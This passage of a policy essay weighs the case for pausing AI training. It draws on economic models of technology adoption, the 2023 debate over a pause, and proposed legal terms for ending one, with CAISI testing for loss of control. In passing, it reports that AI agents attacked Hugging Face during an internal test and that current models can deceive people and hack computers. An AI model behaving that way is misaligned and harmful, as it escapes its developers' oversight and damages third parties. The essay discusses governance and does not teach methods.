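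In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the harm it can do grows with its capabilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits to come. The abstract of the later published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage would be large.

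The model supports a pause less than it seems to, because it is about how fast industries adopt a technology, and a pause on training would leave them free to adopt existing AI models. People in the example also learn very slowly. A year without a disaster lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to 19.2%, so a pause of a year or two is worthwhile only if researchers learn much faster than that by studying AI models. When the government can't set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which doesn't require developers to stop. Industries with low potential for harm could use the technology freely, and the others would have to wait until a set date.

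Joshua Gans, another economist, objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people may discover a technology's harms only by using it. His model has two periods. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 30% chance of also doing harm worth 4. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), but reveals whether it is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 70% chance, people can use it for a second period, with a benefit worth 0.9 today. That adds 0.63 on average, so trying the technology is worth 0.43 overall, whereas waiting reveals nothing about the harm. If people can't stop using the technology once they have adopted it, the second period also loses 0.2 on average, and adopting it is a mistake.

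People can change their minds after a chatbot gives bad advice, but not after an AI system escapes its makers' control. The Hugging Face attack showed that developers can discover some dangerous behaviour by testing a model before customers use it. They could not have discovered it before building the model, so a halt on development would prevent some learning of this kind.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down, and it may care less about harm to society than the regulator does. The best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself and adjusts it as evidence comes in. A company that is too eager goes up to the cap and stops there. A company that stops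 short of it probably knows about some danger that the regulator hasn't seen, so its caution helps society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, and that it is the only such policy the regulator would never have a reason to abandon.

The cap can stay constant for a while, so the result doesn't rule out a pause, but it counts against a pause of fixed length, because the length can't be adjusted as people learn more. The model has only one company and no foreign rivals, so it leaves out the main obstacles to an AI pause.

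### A jump when work resumes

Many of the arguments that a pause would backfire come from a 2023 online debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, summarised the debate and found that nobody would defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Some preferred a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, lasting no longer than careful developers' lead over less careful rivals, while others preferred a "regulatory" pause that would last until an agency was ready to oversee AI.

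Alexander's first objection to a simple pause is that chips would keep improving while training stopped. Companies would then use all the new chips at once when the pause ended, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, companies would have four times as much after a one-year pause. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, companies could train as if they had 11 times as much.

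The jump in capabilities after a pause would probably take them no further than they would have gone without one. The danger is that companies would skip the models in between, which researchers could have used to catch problems while those were still small. A government could prevent this by raising the limit on training runs in steps. If the limit doubled every two months, an elevenfold increase would take about seven months. The AI researcher Nora Belrose doubted that a government would be so patient, because she expected political pressure on it to lift the pause quickly as other countries caught up. A pause that ended without a rule for resuming development could therefore leave the world worse off than no pause.

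### Research that moves and companies that stay ahead

Belrose also expected companies to train models secretly on computers in other countries, and the least careful researchers to move to places without a pause. *Stop the AI Pause*, published by the American free-market think tank R Street a week after the 2023 letter, warned that a halt by democracies alone could erode their advantage over China. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored the treaty against biological weapons. Later rules would also be less effective, because a government has little power over developers who have left or are working in secret.

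David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, replied that most treaties do some good even when they don't fully achieve their aims. He would restrict chip exports to a country only if it neither cooperated with the regulators nor set up its own. Frontier training needs data centres that are hard to hide, so small secret projects would be at a serious disadvantage for some time. Any strict rule gives researchers a reason to leave, but a halt gives them the strongest reason, because they can't do their work at all if they stay.

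Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, was more worried about concentrated power. He opposed regulation that would concentrate AI in a few big companies on the grounds that they were safer, and preferred rules that would help small laboratories catch up. A pause might help them do so, since it would stop the leaders at the frontier while smaller companies continued below it. The greater risk is that the leading companies, still earning money from their existing models, could spend some of it lobbying for later rules to require tests that only they could afford. Legislators could reduce this risk by having the government pay for the tests and by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties.

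### Premises that AI has overtaken since 2023

Belrose thought safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, because theories developed without such models had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right. A better reply now is that today's models can act as agents, deceive people and hack computers, so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause. Belrose's objection still has some force, since certain problems may appear only in stronger models. That is a reason to pause as late as is safe, as supporters of a surgical pause suggested, although people may fail to recognise the right moment.

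The case against a pause in 2023 also assumed that progress would otherwise be gradual. But by Amodei's account, progress has been far from gradual since about the summer of 2026. A pause now might lead to a sudden jump later, but that is a weaker objection than it was because the jump would replace a rise that is already fast.

Most people in the debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so a six-month pause would have had no effect. By 2026 Amodei was calling a delay of only six weeks "very substantial". Expectations about timing have changed too. The forecast that Alexander used put the singularity, when AI progress becomes explosive, at 2040. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027. These milestones differ, but there is clearly much less time to wait for a better moment.

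R Street argued that courts and agencies could manage AI with existing tools, such as recalls of defective products, and develop new ones as actual problems arose. A recall works only after a product is on sale, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test. R Street also emphasised the benefits people would lose in a pause, including better detection of strokes and cancers. Those losses have probably grown as AI has improved, but doctors could still use existing models during a pause on training. The letter had said that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

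The objections about chips, foreign rivals and politics depend less on what AI can do, and they remain largely intact.

### A pause that ends too soon or never ends

A pause can also end before anyone has written the rules. Alexander objected to a simple pause because six months later everyone would be roughly where they had started, except that less careful rivals would have caught up. Legislators often lose interest in a danger once it seems to be under control, and a pause would make AI look under control. Manheim proposed keeping the pause in place until a regulatory agency existed, so that legislators couldn't end it by doing nothing.

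But a pause that continues by default might last indefinitely. Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to nuclear power regulators who became so strict that new construction nearly stopped for decades. Few people want those tests back, so nuclear power is a better example of failure, though high costs also deterred builders.

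Alexander thought that losing AI permanently would be very bad. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI the world had a more than 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe or severe decline within a century. These are personal guesses, and he used them to argue for short, carefully designed pauses.

Manheim doubted that a pause would continue after everyone agreed it was no longer needed, though he accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Alexander added that a permanent ban would be hard to enforce once people could train dangerous models on a laptop. Companies now valued at over a trillion dollars would also lobby hard to end a pause. A pause in the United States alone therefore seems more likely to end too soon than to last forever.

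### Terms for ending a pause

A law that pauses development has to state what would end the pause, who decides whether that has happened, and what follows if nobody decides. It also has to explain how work resumes and what to do if a rival keeps going. A pause of Manheim's kind in the United States might have these terms:

1. No company may train a model with more compute than the largest existing model used.
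2. The pause ends when CAISI, the federal testing body, has tested all the frontier models in use for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It must also have published the standards that the next models have to meet, and an outside panel must have confirmed that the tests work.
3. If CAISI isn't ready after 12 months, the pause ends anyway unless Congress votes to extend it by six months.
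4. However the pause ends, the limit on training runs then doubles every two months, and CAISI can stop the increase if a model fails its tests.
5. Congress must vote within 30 days on whether to continue the pause if a foreign developer releases a clearly more capable model.

The second term sets a condition that officials can meet. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. That goal is more direct, but nobody knows when or whether researchers will reach it. A pause tied to CAISI's readiness would end sooner, perhaps before AI was safe, so the limits in the fourth term would have to manage the remaining risk. Under the third term, supporters of the pause have to find the votes to extend it, which protects against a permanent ban but lets companies try to wait out the pause. A longer pause would also have to cover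 research into algorithms.

These terms would change what companies want from the government. In a race, a company can gain from a slow regulator because it can keep developing models in the meantime. During this pause, it would lose money every month that CAISI was short of staff, so it would have a reason to ask Congress to fund the agency. This is probably the best reason to think a pause could lead to better rules. Companies would also have a reason to lobby for easy tests, which is why the example includes an outside panel.

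A law could create much of the same incentive without stopping training if it barred new releases until CAISI was ready. To pass a pause with these terms, Congress would first have to agree on who tests the models, which dangers they test for and what happens when a model fails. Those decisions are much of the regulation that the pause was supposed to make possible.
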